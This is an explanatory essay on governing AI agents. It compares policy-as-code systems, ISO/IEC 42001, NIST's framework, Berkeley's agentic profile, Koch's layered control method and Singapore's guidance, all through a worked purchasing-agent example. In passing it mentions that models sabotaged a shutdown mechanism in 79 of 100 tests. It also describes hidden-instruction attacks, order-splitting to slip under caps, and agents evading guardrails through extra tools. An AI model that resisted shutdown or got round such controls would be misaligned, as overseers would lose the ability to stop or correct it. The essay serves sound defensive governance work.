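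A validator checks each card before deployment. It confirms, for example, that every required part is present, that the card doesn't expire before it starts and that the bank keeps logs for longer than the interval between reviews. None of the checks that Mavračić describes would catch the overlap or the gap. They also wouldn't catch a limit mistyped as £2 million instead of £2,000, because the validator checks a rule's form, not whether the rule is sensible.

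Mavračić describes the card's use as a cycle of declaring, doing and auditing. Before launch, the bank registers the card's version and a digital fingerprint of its contents, and compliance officers can approve the card. While the agent is running, a gateway applies the rules and logs which rule it applied. Auditors or automated tests later replay the logs against the card. One of the card's targets is that no more than 1% of attempted payments should violate policy over 30 days. For an agent that attempts 100,000 payments in that period, the target allows up to 1,000 violations, and someone at the bank has to decide whether that is acceptable.

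The card can't stop a payment by itself. Mavračić has not yet translated it into the languages that existing policy engines run, leaving that to future work, and also envisages agents reading their own cards and checking their own actions. In that case, the card would be little more than a detailed prompt, with the weakness that Kaptein and colleagues describe. The banking, healthcare and defence examples show that the format can express a range of rules, but not that agents obey them.

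### AgenticRei

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a prototype that does enforce its rules. It uses Rei, a policy language from 2003, to express permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation. Joshi and colleagues argue that widely used policy languages such as Cedar and Rego can decide whether to permit an action but have no built-in way to attach a duty to it. For example, a company may want to let an agent install software on condition that the agent notifies the head of security.

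Their fullest example is a payments agent that may not make high-value payments on its own. When it tries to make one with approval from the treasury, AgenticRei works as follows:

1. **Extract.** Software between the agent and its tools intercepts the call and reduces it to an actor, an action and a resource: the payments agent, execute payment, this transaction. It labels the transaction as high-value and discards any approval from an issuer that the policy does not trust.
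2. **Evaluate.** The policy engine finds a prohibition on high-value payments and a permission for payments with treasury approval. A priority rule puts the permission first, so the engine returns "permit". It also returns an obligation to file a report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, within 15 days.
3. **Apply.** The payment goes ahead. The system adds the obligation to the result that the agent receives and starts tracking the deadline.

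Without the approval, only the prohibition matches, and the system blocks the payment. It also blocks the payment if the engine crashes or takes too long. The language model doesn't affect these decisions, so an attacker who controls the model through a hidden instruction still can't make it execute a prohibited payment.

In preliminary measurements on a single machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, of which the query took less than one. That is fast enough to check every action without noticeably slowing agents down. The measurements don't test whether the rules are correct or how the system performs under a large company's traffic. The prototype also simulates the check on approvals by matching the issuer's name instead of verifying a cryptographic signature, and Joshi and colleagues are still connecting it to the software that companies use to run agents.

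AgenticRei enforces prohibitions more firmly than obligations. It can always withhold a payment, but it can't make an agent file a required report. It can only record the duty, track the deadline and alert someone if the agent misses it, so the company needs a person whose job is to respond.

Joshi and colleagues also hope to prevent what they call authority creep, in which companies gradually relax an agent's confirmation steps until a cautious pilot has the powers of a high-risk system, though nobody decided that it should. When the spending threshold is part of the policy, raising it becomes a recorded change, and every later decision carries a fingerprint of the rules in force. This is a good answer to the procurement scenario in the Australian guidance, where the company checked the agent's broad permissions only once. But a record doesn't ensure that the right person made the change.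 Joshi and colleagues say that a protocol requiring a higher authority to approve it is still an open problem.

### Machine-readable permission to operate

Both of these proposals govern an agent's individual actions. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) would add a decision on whether the system may operate in a given setting at all. Saparning argues that existing instruments can't provide this decision because NIST's framework has no thresholds, an ISO certificate shows only that a company followed procedures, and audit reports aren't binding. The EU AI Act does impose binding duties, but Saparning objects that its assessments are periodic and rely on documents. The claim that existing instruments can't decide whether a system may operate is too strong for the Act, which bans some uses outright. It is fairer to NIST's framework, which leaves the organisation to set the standard.

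The proposed scheme scores each deployment from 0 to 100 on five dimensions: risk, alignment with human goals and professional norms, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. Regulators set a minimum score for each dimension, which can differ between countries and uses. A deployment must meet all five minimums, so a high score on one dimension can't make up for a low score on another. If the minimum for hospitals were 80 on every dimension, a deployment that scored 95 on four and 60 on human control would fail. In safety-critical settings, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also meet the minimum.

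A system that passes receives a digitally signed certificate that has an expiry date and is tied to a fingerprint of the evidence. Hospitals, insurers and regulators could check the certificate automatically, and an authority could revoke it after an incident or a significant change to the system. Saparning expects insurers to do most of the enforcing by refusing to cover systems without a certificate.

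As written, the rule would approve dangerous systems and reject safe ones. It requires a risk score of at least 80, but Saparning defines that score as the expected probability and severity of harm, so a higher score means a more dangerous system. The score for effects on third parties has the same problem. Saparning elsewhere treats a falling risk score as a reason to suspend a system, so Saparning probably intended higher scores to mean safer systems. Inverting both scores would fix the rule.

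Measurement is a harder problem. The score for third-party effects is meant to cover discrimination, lost jobs and geopolitical consequences, and NIST's warning about the lack of agreed measures applies to it too. Saparning reports no trial of the scheme. Until someone shows that independent assessors would give the same system similar scores, the certificate would make a debatable judgement look more exact than it is.

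### How much the authors want to replace

Sharma comes closest to the extreme version, arguing that for agents in high-stakes regulated settings, governance must be built into the system's design rather than remain a procedural gate. But people still write and sign the policies in Sharma's design, and Sharma maps the controls to NIST's framework. Saparning writes about making law "executable" but says the scheme is not intended to replace statutory frameworks. Mavračić presents Policy Cards as a way to implement existing frameworks, with compliance specialists writing the rules so that engineers don't have to interpret the law. Joshi and colleagues claim to cover only the part of the standards that governs agents' actions.

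Other work takes much the same position. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes its runtime model as complementary to NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends adapting the NIST and ISO frameworks to agents so that companies avoid isolated or duplicate controls. Even Erik P, who wants a check on every high-impact action, told NIST that technical controls alone do not settle who is accountable.

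### Who writes the rules

Someone has to write the rules, approve them and change them when the business changes. *SARC* (2026), which proposes an architecture for governing agents, points out that a policy engine can evaluate a rule but "cannot tell you which predicate to write" (a predicate is the condition the rule tests). The manufacturer, for example, would still have to choose its agent's spending limit.

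One reply is that companies needn't start from nothing. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (2025) proposes open working groups of experts in fields such as medical imaging, who would turn governance requirements into coded templates, then test, publish and update them. Kaptein and colleagues also suggest templates, so that a compliance officer can choose a rule and fill in the numbers without programming. They would run each new rule in a mode that only flags violations before letting it block anything.

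A good library of templates would save a lot of work, which supports the moderate version of the case. A small manufacturer might need a few hours to make decisions instead of months to draft rules. But someone with authority over the budget would still have to fill in the numbers. The working groups would also be governance bodies, with members to choose and disputes to settle. And a policy engine will keep applying last year's limit after the company has changed its suppliers and doubled its orders. NIST asks organisations to plan periodic reviews of their whole risk management process, and these might reveal that the limit is out of date.

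### What a rule can lose

The Blueprint also claims that coded rules have a single interpretation. That is true for the computer, but its interpretation may not be what anybody wanted. Koch argues that some duties, such as fairness and proportionality, need judgement in context, and that a fixed rule oversimplifies them. Suppose the manufacturer has a policy of treating suppliers fairly, and an engineer turns it into a rule that the agent must get three quotes for every order. The agent could comply fully by getting quotes from its usual supplier and the same two expensive firms each time, then giving the order to the usual supplier. Sharma accepts that an action that follows the coded rules but causes harm goes ahead with "a clean compliance record". The evidence that makes coded rules attractive can therefore be misleading.

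Meaning can be lost even when the duty is fairly precise. Joshi and colleagues say their payments agent must file a report for permitted transactions above a reporting threshold. Their code ties the duty to treasury approval and doesn't check the threshold, so a small approved payment would also trigger a report. The policy as printed also denies whatever it doesn't expressly permit, so it blocks every ordinary payment without approval. Specialists in policy languages made these slips in an example they chose themselves, though it is only an illustration and a real deployment would presumably load further rules.

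Defenders of coded rules have two good replies. The first is that a rule can send difficult cases to a person, which is why all of these systems can pause an action or ask for approval. This helps if the rule flags the difficult cases and the person has time to think. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer facing a long block of text under time pressure may approve whatever appears. The second reply is that some duties may be unsuitable for runtime rules, and Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, propose a test for identifying them.

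The other reply is that a broad duty in a policy document may have no effect at all. A rule requiring three quotes captures fairness poorly, but a supplier who loses out can cite it, and the company can see how it works in practice and improve it. A promise to "treat suppliers fairly" that nobody connects to the agent gives the supplier much less basis for a complaint. This is a strong argument for writing the rule, and also a reason to keep the original duty, because without it the company would have no standard for judging the rule poor.

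## The case for putting governance frameworks first

Every rule in a policy engine begins with a person's decision. The case for putting governance frameworks first is that a company should make its decisions about an agent deliberately and in advance, and base the technical controls on them. A company that starts with a catalogue of controls could build excellent safeguards around an agent that it should never have deployed. Under the governance-first approach, the manufacturer would decide what its purchasing agent is for, how much it may lose and who is responsible for it before choosing filters and limits.

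NIST recommends roughly this order, with governance first. Organisations may carry out the functions of its AI framework in any order, but NIST assumes they already have a governance structure. It expects most of them to put the Govern outcomes in place before starting on the Map function.

### Decisions that a catalogue leaves open

A catalogue such as ARC can list the risks of letting an agent order bolts, but it doesn't help the company decide whether it needs an agent for the job. NIST's framework includes an early go/no-go decision and has organisations consider "viable non-AI alternative systems". The guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that a company deciding whether to use a system consider the required approvals, the legal requirements and the cost of monitoring and maintenance. The manufacturer might find that its buyers would spend longer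 checking the agent's orders than placing the orders themselves.

The company must also decide how much risk to tolerate, since even ARC leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes five levels of "allowed autonomy", based on how much accountability an organisation will assume for an agent rather than on what the agent can do. Across the top three levels, control shifts from supervising the agent as it runs, to setting rules in advance, to delegating authority to it. According to the paper, most real applications will probably stay within the lowest three levels. The choice of level depends partly on whether people can undo the agent's actions. They can usually reverse a coding agent's changes to a repository, but not the commands an agent sends to a chemical plant. The purchasing agent falls in between, because a supplier may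 accept a cancellation but a fraudster won't return the money.

Governance frameworks also address whose interests count. A small supplier that loses business because the agent can't read its quotes has been harmed, but that harm would be hard to place among ARC's nine hazards. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to identify the parties with an interest in its AI systems and to assess the consequences for individuals, groups and societies. *AI Security Priorities* goes further and would include stakeholders in defining acceptable risk and the thresholds for intervention. Under the ISO standard, though, the company decides which parties are relevant and which of their requirements it will address, so it can consider the supplier's interests without giving the supplier a say in the decision.

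Withdrawing an agent is partly a technical matter, and any decent catalogue of controls includes an off switch. Deciding when to use it is harder if the agent works fairly well but makes slightly more mistakes each month. NIST's framework calls for someone to be responsible for the off switch and for a way of retiring systems that doesn't create new risks. For the purchasing agent, that would mean revoking its credentials, handing its open orders to a person and making sure someone can still handle them.

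Finally, someone has to be accountable for any harm. A log can show which rule permitted a fraudulent order, but not which department should bear the loss. Both NIST's framework and the ISO standard have the company assign this responsibility in advance.

### Harms that no filter removes

Some harms develop while every technical control works as intended. If the agent places all routine orders for three years, the buyers may forget how to negotiate, and new staff may never learn. The ISO guidance includes "employment and staff skilling" among the matters to consider when documenting an impact assessment. A gateway could help by sending every twentieth order to a human buyer, but only after someone has decided that negotiating skill is worth the extra wages. Similarly, software can show that small suppliers' share of orders has fallen from 30% to 10%, but a person has to judge whether the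 cause is worse prices or an unfair process.

This argument is easy to overstate, because technical measures can reduce both harms and a framework doesn't remove them either. An impact assessment that records the buyers' declining skills won't help preserve those skills unless the company acts on it.

Catalogues also age quickly, as ARC's outdated examples show. A company that installed every recommended control at launch could be missing several important ones a year later. ISO/IEC 42001 addresses this by requiring a new risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes occur. But a catalogue's maintainers can also update it, as GovTech does. The main risk is that a company installs the listed controls once and never revisits them, which could happen with or without a framework.

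### The purchasing agent under ISO/IEC 42001

Suppose the manufacturer adopts the ISO standard before it launches its agent. The company records the agent's purpose and its own role as a user of another firm's AI. Senior managers approve an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The company then sets its risk criteria, one of which is that mistaken or fraudulent orders above $2,000 in a week are unacceptable.

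The company then does a risk assessment, which covers the possible consequences for the company, individuals and society, and how likely they are. The standard requires a process that can give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. This requirement is demanding because ARC's scores depend heavily on individual judgement. An impact assessment covers the agent's intended use and its foreseeable misuse, such as a buyer adjusting the agent's instructions to favour a friend's firm.

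In its risk assessment, the company judges forged supplier emails an unacceptable risk and decides to reduce it. The treatment plan includes a filter, a cap on each order and a phone call to the supplier before anyone changes its bank details. Annex A of the standard contains none of these measures, so the company has to find them elsewhere, perhaps in the ARC catalogue. In this sense the technical controls are an output of the framework, because the company consults the catalogue to treat a risk it has already judged unacceptable.

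The statement of applicability then records what the company has chosen and why. Part of it might look like this:

| Control | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs while the agent is in use (Annex A) | Include | Staff must be able to trace a disputed order |
| Process for checking suppliers (Annex A) | Include | Another firm supplies the model |
| Management of data for developing AI (Annex A) | Exclude | The company doesn't train or adapt the model |
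| $10,000 cap on each order (the company's own) | Include | Limits the loss from a forged email |

Managers approve the plan and the remaining risk, and once the agent is in operation, the company has to monitor whether the controls work. In June, an attacker gets three orders of $9,000 through in one day, each below the cap. A policy engine alone would have logged the orders as permitted and kept applying the same cap. The standard requires the company to correct the problem, deal with the consequences, look for the cause and determine whether similar failures exist or could occur elsewhere. The company finds that a second agent, which books freight, has the same kind of cap. It replaces both caps with limits on each supplier's weekly total and later reviews whether the change worked.

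An internal audit checks whether the company is following its own requirements and the standard, and whether it has put the management system into effect. The standard requires objective and impartial auditors, so the engineer who built the gateway shouldn't audit it. The results go to relevant managers and feed into a periodic review by top management, which also considers trends in failures and changes in the company's circumstances, such as a doubling of its purchasing since the launch. Top management must then decide on improvements and any changes to the system.

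### The purchasing agent under NIST's framework

NIST's framework has no such sequence. It lists 72 outcomes, called subcategories, and each organisation chooses which to pursue and how. Several of them would raise questions about the purchasing agent that a technical review could easily miss:

| Subcategory | Outcome | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.6 | The organisation can keep an inventory of its AI systems | The agent and its owner appear on a central list |
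| Govern 6.2 | It has contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party AI | Buyers take over if the model becomes unavailable |
| Map 3.2 | It examines the costs of errors, including non-monetary ones | A late order could stop the production line |
| Map 3.3 | It specifies the scope of the application | The agent buys standard parts from approved suppliers only |
| Measure 1.1 | It documents risks that it won't or can't measure | Nobody knows how often a new kind of hidden instruction would succeed |
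| Measure 3.3 | Affected people can report problems and appeal | A supplier can contest a rejected quote |
| Manage 2.3 | It follows procedures for responding to previously unknown risks | Staff know whom to call and can suspend ordering |

Map 3.3 leads directly to a technical control because engineers can turn the approved scope into a list of permitted products and suppliers. Measure 1.1 is useful because a risk without a number is easily left out of a spreadsheet, and writing it down makes it harder for managers to treat it as zero. The right of appeal may provide information missing from the logs, since a wrongly rejected supplier has a strong reason to complain.

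Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* argues that the two frameworks already provide the structure that security teams need. It proposes that every agent have an owner, a clear purpose, limited access and a planned lifecycle. Temporary agents would expire automatically, and an agent would always have narrower authority than the person it supports. These are good rules, but the last two come from applying the frameworks, and an engineer could not take them directly from either one. Critics who call the frameworks too abstract for agents are objecting that they leave out this step.

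### The Berkeley profile

The main reply to that complaint is the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, which the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published in February 2026. Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues wrote it to extend NIST's framework to agents. The profile adds specific guidance under all four of the framework's functions, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

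Under Govern, an organisation writes policies on what authority an agent has, which tools it can access and whether it may set its own sub-goals. It also places the agent on a scale from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where people only observe. At L4 and L5, the profile calls for emergency shutdown, comprehensive logs and role-based permissions. The profile divides security duties among model developers, vendors, buyers and users. As a buyer, the manufacturer would require its vendor to disclose the agent's autonomy level and would write safeguards into the contract.

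Under Map, the profile describes risks that arise when agents act on each other's output. For example, one agent could invent a delivery date, and another could place an emergency order because of it. The profile also covers the risks of combined capabilities, which ARC's register handles poorly. Because an agent that is safe alone may not be safe in a group, organisations should assess how agents behave together.

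The guidance under Measure is more practical than NIST's general call for testing. Evaluators compare a group of agents with single agents doing parts of the same task, with people where possible, and with the system's own earlier results. They also test under bad conditions, such as a partial system failure or a tight deadline. For security, they start with protections outside the model and then test how well the model resists hidden instructions.

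Manage has the most detailed advice. Automated monitoring covers routine actions, people review unusual or high-stakes ones, and a senior committee handles the most critical cases. A person approves any communication that leaves the organisation. Staff should treat an agent as untrusted and confine it if they can't see enough of its reasoning. Some events trigger a partial or complete shutdown, and the organisation then investigates the cause and makes the necessary changes before restarting the agent.

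The profile largely addresses the criticism that the framework is too abstract, but mostly by adding technical controls. Much of the material under Manage would fit in a control catalogue. The profile therefore supports the view that a framework can lead to concrete controls, but it also suggests that NIST's original text was too general to do so for agents.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for managing the risks of agents, but argues that its controls don't match the risks it describes. The profile recommends human checkpoints after, for instance, a certain number of calls to outside software. The article objects that the agent may already have made the important decisions by then. The profile also cites models sabotaging a shutdown mechanism in 79 out of 100 tests but, according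 to the article, doesn't explain how its own shutdown controls would survive such behaviour. The article adds that shutting down an agent doesn't stop other agents to which it has passed tasks.

The objection about checkpoints is only partly fair. A gateway can pause an agent before any tool call, and the profile recommends approval before external communications and checks on an agent's plans before it carries them out. The point about delegation is stronger. If the purchasing agent has asked a second agent to chase deliveries, switching off the first may leave the second sending emails and holding valid credentials. The article recommends its author's own catalogue of 48 controls, which includes approval gates and containment across agents. These would probably help, but the company would still have to decide which actions need approval.

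### NIST's revision of its framework

NIST is revising the framework that underlies the Berkeley profile. The framework's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), states that "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised", and in August 2026 NIST still described the new version as in progress. Some vendors' websites refer to a version 2.0 as already published, but NIST's pages don't support this.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. That would affect at least one whole category under Govern, the one that prioritises workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. A framework can prompt a company to think about whose interests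 count, but which interests the framework mentions depends partly on politics.

None of those instructions concerns agents. NIST has published a profile for generative AI and, in April 2026, a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile. Its work on agents includes a separate AI Agent Standards Initiative, which it launched in February 2026 to address interoperability, identity and security (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026).

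### Compliance on paper

ISO/IEC 42001 partly answers Koch's objection that an organisation can satisfy a framework while its agent lacks working controls. If the manufacturer's treatment plan includes an order cap and nobody installs it, the company is violating the standard, and a competent audit should find the gap.

The answer is much weaker when the plan is poor. The standard defines effectiveness as how far an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so a company with an undemanding plan can count as very effective. If managers classified changes to bank details as a minor risk and documented their reasons, an attentive auditor might challenge them, but the standard has no rule against letting the agent make such changes.

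Another difficulty is that the argument from decisions shows only that every company needs some governance. A company can make all these decisions without a formal framework such as ISO/IEC 42001. The owner of a ten-person firm might decide in an afternoon to let an agent spend $500 a week, to check its orders every Friday and to accept any loss personally, and that would be good governance. A framework becomes more useful as the firm grows, because the person who sets the limit, the engineer who enforces it and the manager who pays for mistakes may never meet.

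### Does adopting a framework change practice?

There is little direct evidence that adopting either framework makes agents safer. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) left the evaluation of its framework, including ways to measure improvements in trustworthiness, to future work. In the meantime, NIST encouraged organisations to evaluate the results themselves.

There is more evidence on the ISO standard. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a method for scoring AI risk, cites two empirical studies of organisations that adopted the standard: Mazzinghy and colleagues (2025) in logistics, and Ranjbar and colleagues (2024) in clinical settings. According to *CORTEX*, both reported benefits, including gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust. Resilience is relevant to safety, but greater customer trust doesn't show that a company's AI fails less.

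*TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK implemented the standard for its AI assistant. The company built on its existing information security system, started a database of AI risk research for all staff to use, and defined metrics for monitoring the assistant. These are real changes in practice, but the account comes from the company itself and doesn't compare the assistant's failures before and after implementation.

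The most detailed study of developers, *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), is less encouraging. It examined an AI startup that already held ISO/IEC 42001 certification and had about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer. In November 2025, eight members of the team spent 90 minutes discussing 14 requirements drawn from the EU AI Act and rated each for impact and effort.

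The developers valued requirements that helped users or made their own work easier. They were keen on logging because customers' descriptions of errors were often incomplete, and the company installed a monitoring tool that served both debugging and compliance. But they placed formal risk management in the chart's high-effort, low-impact "Money Pit" because they thought it served auditors. Before the workshop, AI governance had existed mainly in the governance officer's head and in documents that others rarely used. One resulting action was to tell the team about the company's ISO/IEC 42001 risk management, the standard's central process.

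The study shows that a company can hold the certificate while its developers see little value in formal risk management. It also gives some support to the case for technical controls, since the team readily adopted a control that solved a problem they already had. The study covers one small company, and the workshop dealt with the AI Act, so it doesn't measure the effect of certification.

Yet a governance exercise connected that control to the legal requirement, and the company turned the workshop's results into a 12-month plan with tasks in its usual project software. Two participants wrote afterwards that they had begun to see regulation as a possible source of product improvements. Seven of the eight still agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and resources, and Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos don't know whether the change in attitude will last under the pressure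 of everyday work.

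## The case for combining the two in layers

Most work on governing agents takes a position between the two cases above. It holds that a company needs both a governance framework, to set aims and assign responsibility for them, and a control catalogue, to supply the mechanisms. The manufacturer's managers would decide that the purchasing agent may buy only from suppliers they trust, and its engineers would find or build a control to enforce that decision.

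The general advice to use both is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't tell the company whether a particular requirement belongs in code, in a quarterly review or in a manager's judgement. To be useful, it needs a rule for deciding where each requirement belongs. Christopher Koch, an independent researcher, proposes one in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*.

### Koch's method

Koch begins by separating four things that people often run together:

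- A **governance objective** is a goal such as accountability or least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its job needs. It often comes from a standard, a regulation or the company's own policy.
- A **technical control** is a mechanism meant to achieve some part of that goal.
- A **runtime guardrail** is a technical control that acts while the agent is running.
- **Assurance evidence** is material that shows which controls exist, whether they ran and what effect they had, such as a log or an audit report.

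An organization can write "least privilege" into a policy without removing any of an agent's permissions, and a log can prove that a guardrail ran even if the agent was unsafe.

The method has five steps. The company states the objective, rewrites it as a structured record, judges whether software could enforce it at run time, assigns it to one or more layers, and names the evidence and the owner. The structured record is a tuple, an ordered list with a fixed number of places:

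κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Here κ is the control. Koch illustrates the other symbols with a rule for a procurement agent, "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders":

| Element | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Who is acting: a person, an agent or a sub-agent | The procurement agent |
| x | The type of action | Create a purchase order |
| r | The resource or outside effect that the control protects | The vendor record |
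| φ | The condition that must hold, or the relevant context | The vendor is on the approved list |
| δ | The decision: allow, deny, escalate, log only or rewrite | Allow if the condition holds, otherwise deny |
| ε | The evidence that the control must produce | A signed record of the decision |
| o | The accountable owner | The procurement department |

The full tuple is therefore:

κ = ⟨procurement agent, create purchase order, vendor record, vendor is on the approved list, allow or deny, signed decision record, procurement department⟩

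The first five elements closely match the actor, action, resource, condition and effect in one of Mavračić's policy cards. A policy card identifies its owner once, for the whole card, while Koch attaches an owner and a piece of evidence to every control. Having an owner for each control is useful if procurement is responsible for one rule and the security team for another.

Writing a rule in this form also makes its gaps easier to see. The condition φ depends on the approved list, but the tuple doesn't restrict who can add a vendor to that list. If the agent can add one itself, the control gives very little protection, so the company needs a second tuple for changes to the list. It needs a third for changes to vendors' bank details, because an order to an approved vendor passes the check even if a fraudster has redirected the payment.

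### Which requirements software can enforce

Koch offers six criteria for deciding whether a requirement suits a runtime guardrail. Koch gives each requirement only an overall rating, but applying the criteria one at a time shows why the approved-vendor rule rates high and a requirement to rank suppliers fairly rates low:

| Criterion | A requirement suits runtime enforcement if | Only approved vendors | Fair supplier ranking |
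|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | Someone must prevent the harm before the action | Yes, since an order may commit the company | Mostly no, since unfairness tends to show over many rankings |
| Observability | Software can see the relevant facts beforehand | Yes, the order identifies the vendor | Only partly, since a supplier's side of the story may be missing |
| Determinacy of the rule | The policy can be a crisp rule | Yes, a vendor is on the list or not | No, people disagree about what is fair |
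| Need for judgement | Little social or ethical judgement is necessary | Yes, once someone has made the list | No, judgement is central |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Partly, since a vendor may accept a cancellation | Partly, since the company can correct later rankings but not return lost business |
| Clarity of evidence | A log can show clearly what the control did | Yes | No, a log shows the ranking but not whether it was fair |

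Koch calls the six criteria heuristic, and they have no weights or pass mark. Koch also mentions a condition that is not among the six, that the interruption has to be tolerable in practice. It belongs with them, because a rule that held every one of the purchasing agent's orders for a manager could do well on all six criteria and still bring purchasing to a halt.

After judging a requirement, the company assigns it to one or more of four layers. The governance objective layer holds the aim, its owner, and any thresholds or exceptions. The design-time layer covers what engineers settle before the agent runs, such as its tools, credentials and sandbox (a closed environment where mistakes can't spread). The runtime layer has the policy checks, approval gates and ways to contain an agent that misbehaves. The assurance layer consists of logs, audits, incident reviews and monitoring for gradual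 changes in performance. Escalation to a person applies to all four layers and is the default for ambiguous or high-impact decisions.

Governance frameworks mostly cover objectives and assurance, while control catalogues mostly cover design and runtime. But a single requirement often needs several layers, so a company can't just split its requirements between the compliance team and the engineers.

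### Five requirements for a procurement agent

Koch tests the method on an imaginary agent much like the manufacturer's. The agent searches approved catalogues, retrieves contract data, compares quotes, drafts purchase orders, messages vendors, and requests approval. The company sets five requirements for it.

The approved-vendor rule is highly enforceable at run time. Engineers restrict the agent to the company's vendor directory, and a runtime check compares the vendor's ID with the approved list before the agent creates an order. A signed trace of the lookup, the decision and the order provides the evidence.

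The requirement that a person approve purchases above EUR 5,000 also rates high, because the amount is known in advance and comparing it with a threshold takes no judgement. An approval gate holds the order until an authorised person approves it, and a tamper-proof log records who approved it and when. Koch points out that the figure is illustrative and doesn't come from ISO or NIST, so the company has to choose its own.

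Splitting an order would get around this gate, as it would the manufacturer's cap, unless the gate kept a running total. The case study doesn't address this, but Koch elsewhere proposes evaluating controls partly on whether they account for an agent's earlier steps.

The third requirement, that the agent may access only the systems necessary for procurement, rates high to medium. Engineers enforce it mostly at design time by issuing narrow credentials, and runtime checks authorise particular tools and actions. The evidence is the permissions issued and the logs of successful and refused access. Koch argues that runtime guardrails work best when the design has already narrowed what an agent can do. For example, if the agent also had a general web browser, it might order through a supplier's website without creating a purchase order for the approved-vendor guardrail to check.

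Supplier ranking should also "remain fair, explainable, and contestable". Koch rates this requirement low because it is too open-ended for a fixed check before each action, and instead assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. The evidence would include an audit report, a template for explanations and a register of exceptions. An auditor could review a year's rankings and ask why new suppliers rarely came first, a pattern that a check on a single order could not reveal.

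This rating seems right for fairness but too low for the rest of the requirement. A gateway could block a rejection that lacked a reason or a contact for appeals. It couldn't check whether the reason was good, but it would enforce part of what makes a ranking explainable and contestable. The result therefore depends on how finely a company divides its requirements, and the method would be better with an explicit step for splitting them.

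The last requirement is that people can attribute and replay every action that changes something, such as issuing an order. It rates medium to high. It belongs to two layers because software must record the action as it happens, while storage, replay and review come later. The record must include the tools the agent called, the inputs it gave them, the results and the outcome of each policy check.

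Koch describes the work as a "position-plus-method paper" and hasn't tested the method on a deployed agent. Koch also relied on public summaries of the ISO standards, so the claims about what the standards leave out are not based on a clause-by-clause reading. A simple test could give several teams the same requirements and check whether they assign them to the same layers. The teams might well disagree, because the criteria are heuristic and there is no pass mark.

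Koch says a fuller evaluation should measure how many harmful actions the controls catch, how many harmless ones they block, how much extra work they create for reviewers, and whether an outsider could later work out which rule applied. It should also measure "policy fidelity", or whether a control keeps the meaning of the original objective. The three-quotes rule for treating suppliers fairly would probably fail on this measure. The method is a sensible checklist for a design review, but there is no evidence yet that companies using it have fewer failures.

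### Singapore's framework

Singapore's official guidance takes a layered approach. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) announced it in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the framework recommends both technical and non-technical measures and holds humans ultimately accountable.

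The framework has four dimensions:

1. **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** The organisation chooses a suitable use for the agent and limits its tools, data and permissions.
2. **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** It divides up responsibilities and decides which actions need a person's approval.
3. **Implement technical controls and processes.** It builds in controls, tests the agent, releases it gradually and keeps monitoring it.
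4. **Enable end-user responsibility.** It tells users what the agent can do and trains those who work with it.

Only one dimension has "technical controls" in its name, but others also include technical measures. The first includes giving each agent its own verifiable identity, and the second includes automatic alerts. The fourth has no obvious counterpart among Koch's layers. This is a gap in Koch's scheme, because when a guardrail escalates a strange order to a buyer, the buyer has to be able to recognize that it is strange.

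IMDA gives a short table of example controls covering planning, tools, communication protocols and interactions between agents. One example is to have agents exchange structured messages instead of free text, so that one is less likely to pass unintended instructions to another. IMDA refers readers to the Cyber Security Agency's addendum and GovTech's ARC Framework for a fuller list. Dividing the work this way is easier than it would be for a company pairing NIST's framework with a catalogue from elsewhere, because the teams know each other. GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk Capability Framework* credits both the ministry and the Cyber Security Agency with feedback.

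Keeping the catalogues separate lets their maintainers add a new control without anyone rewriting the framework. But the framework's references to them can go out of date. When IMDA last updated version 1.5, on 5 June 2026, it linked to a draft of the Cyber Security Agency's addendum. Baker McKenzie reports that the agency announced the final text on 17 June.

IMDA's first version had the same four dimensions and the same referral, but no case studies. After feedback from more than 60 companies, version 1.5 added case studies, a process for reviewing changes to an agent, and advice on choosing between kinds of control. IMDA now advises organisations to prefer fixed rules in the surrounding system over instructions in the agent's prompt, especially for riskier actions. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, engineers should remove its access rather than just tell it not to use the tool.

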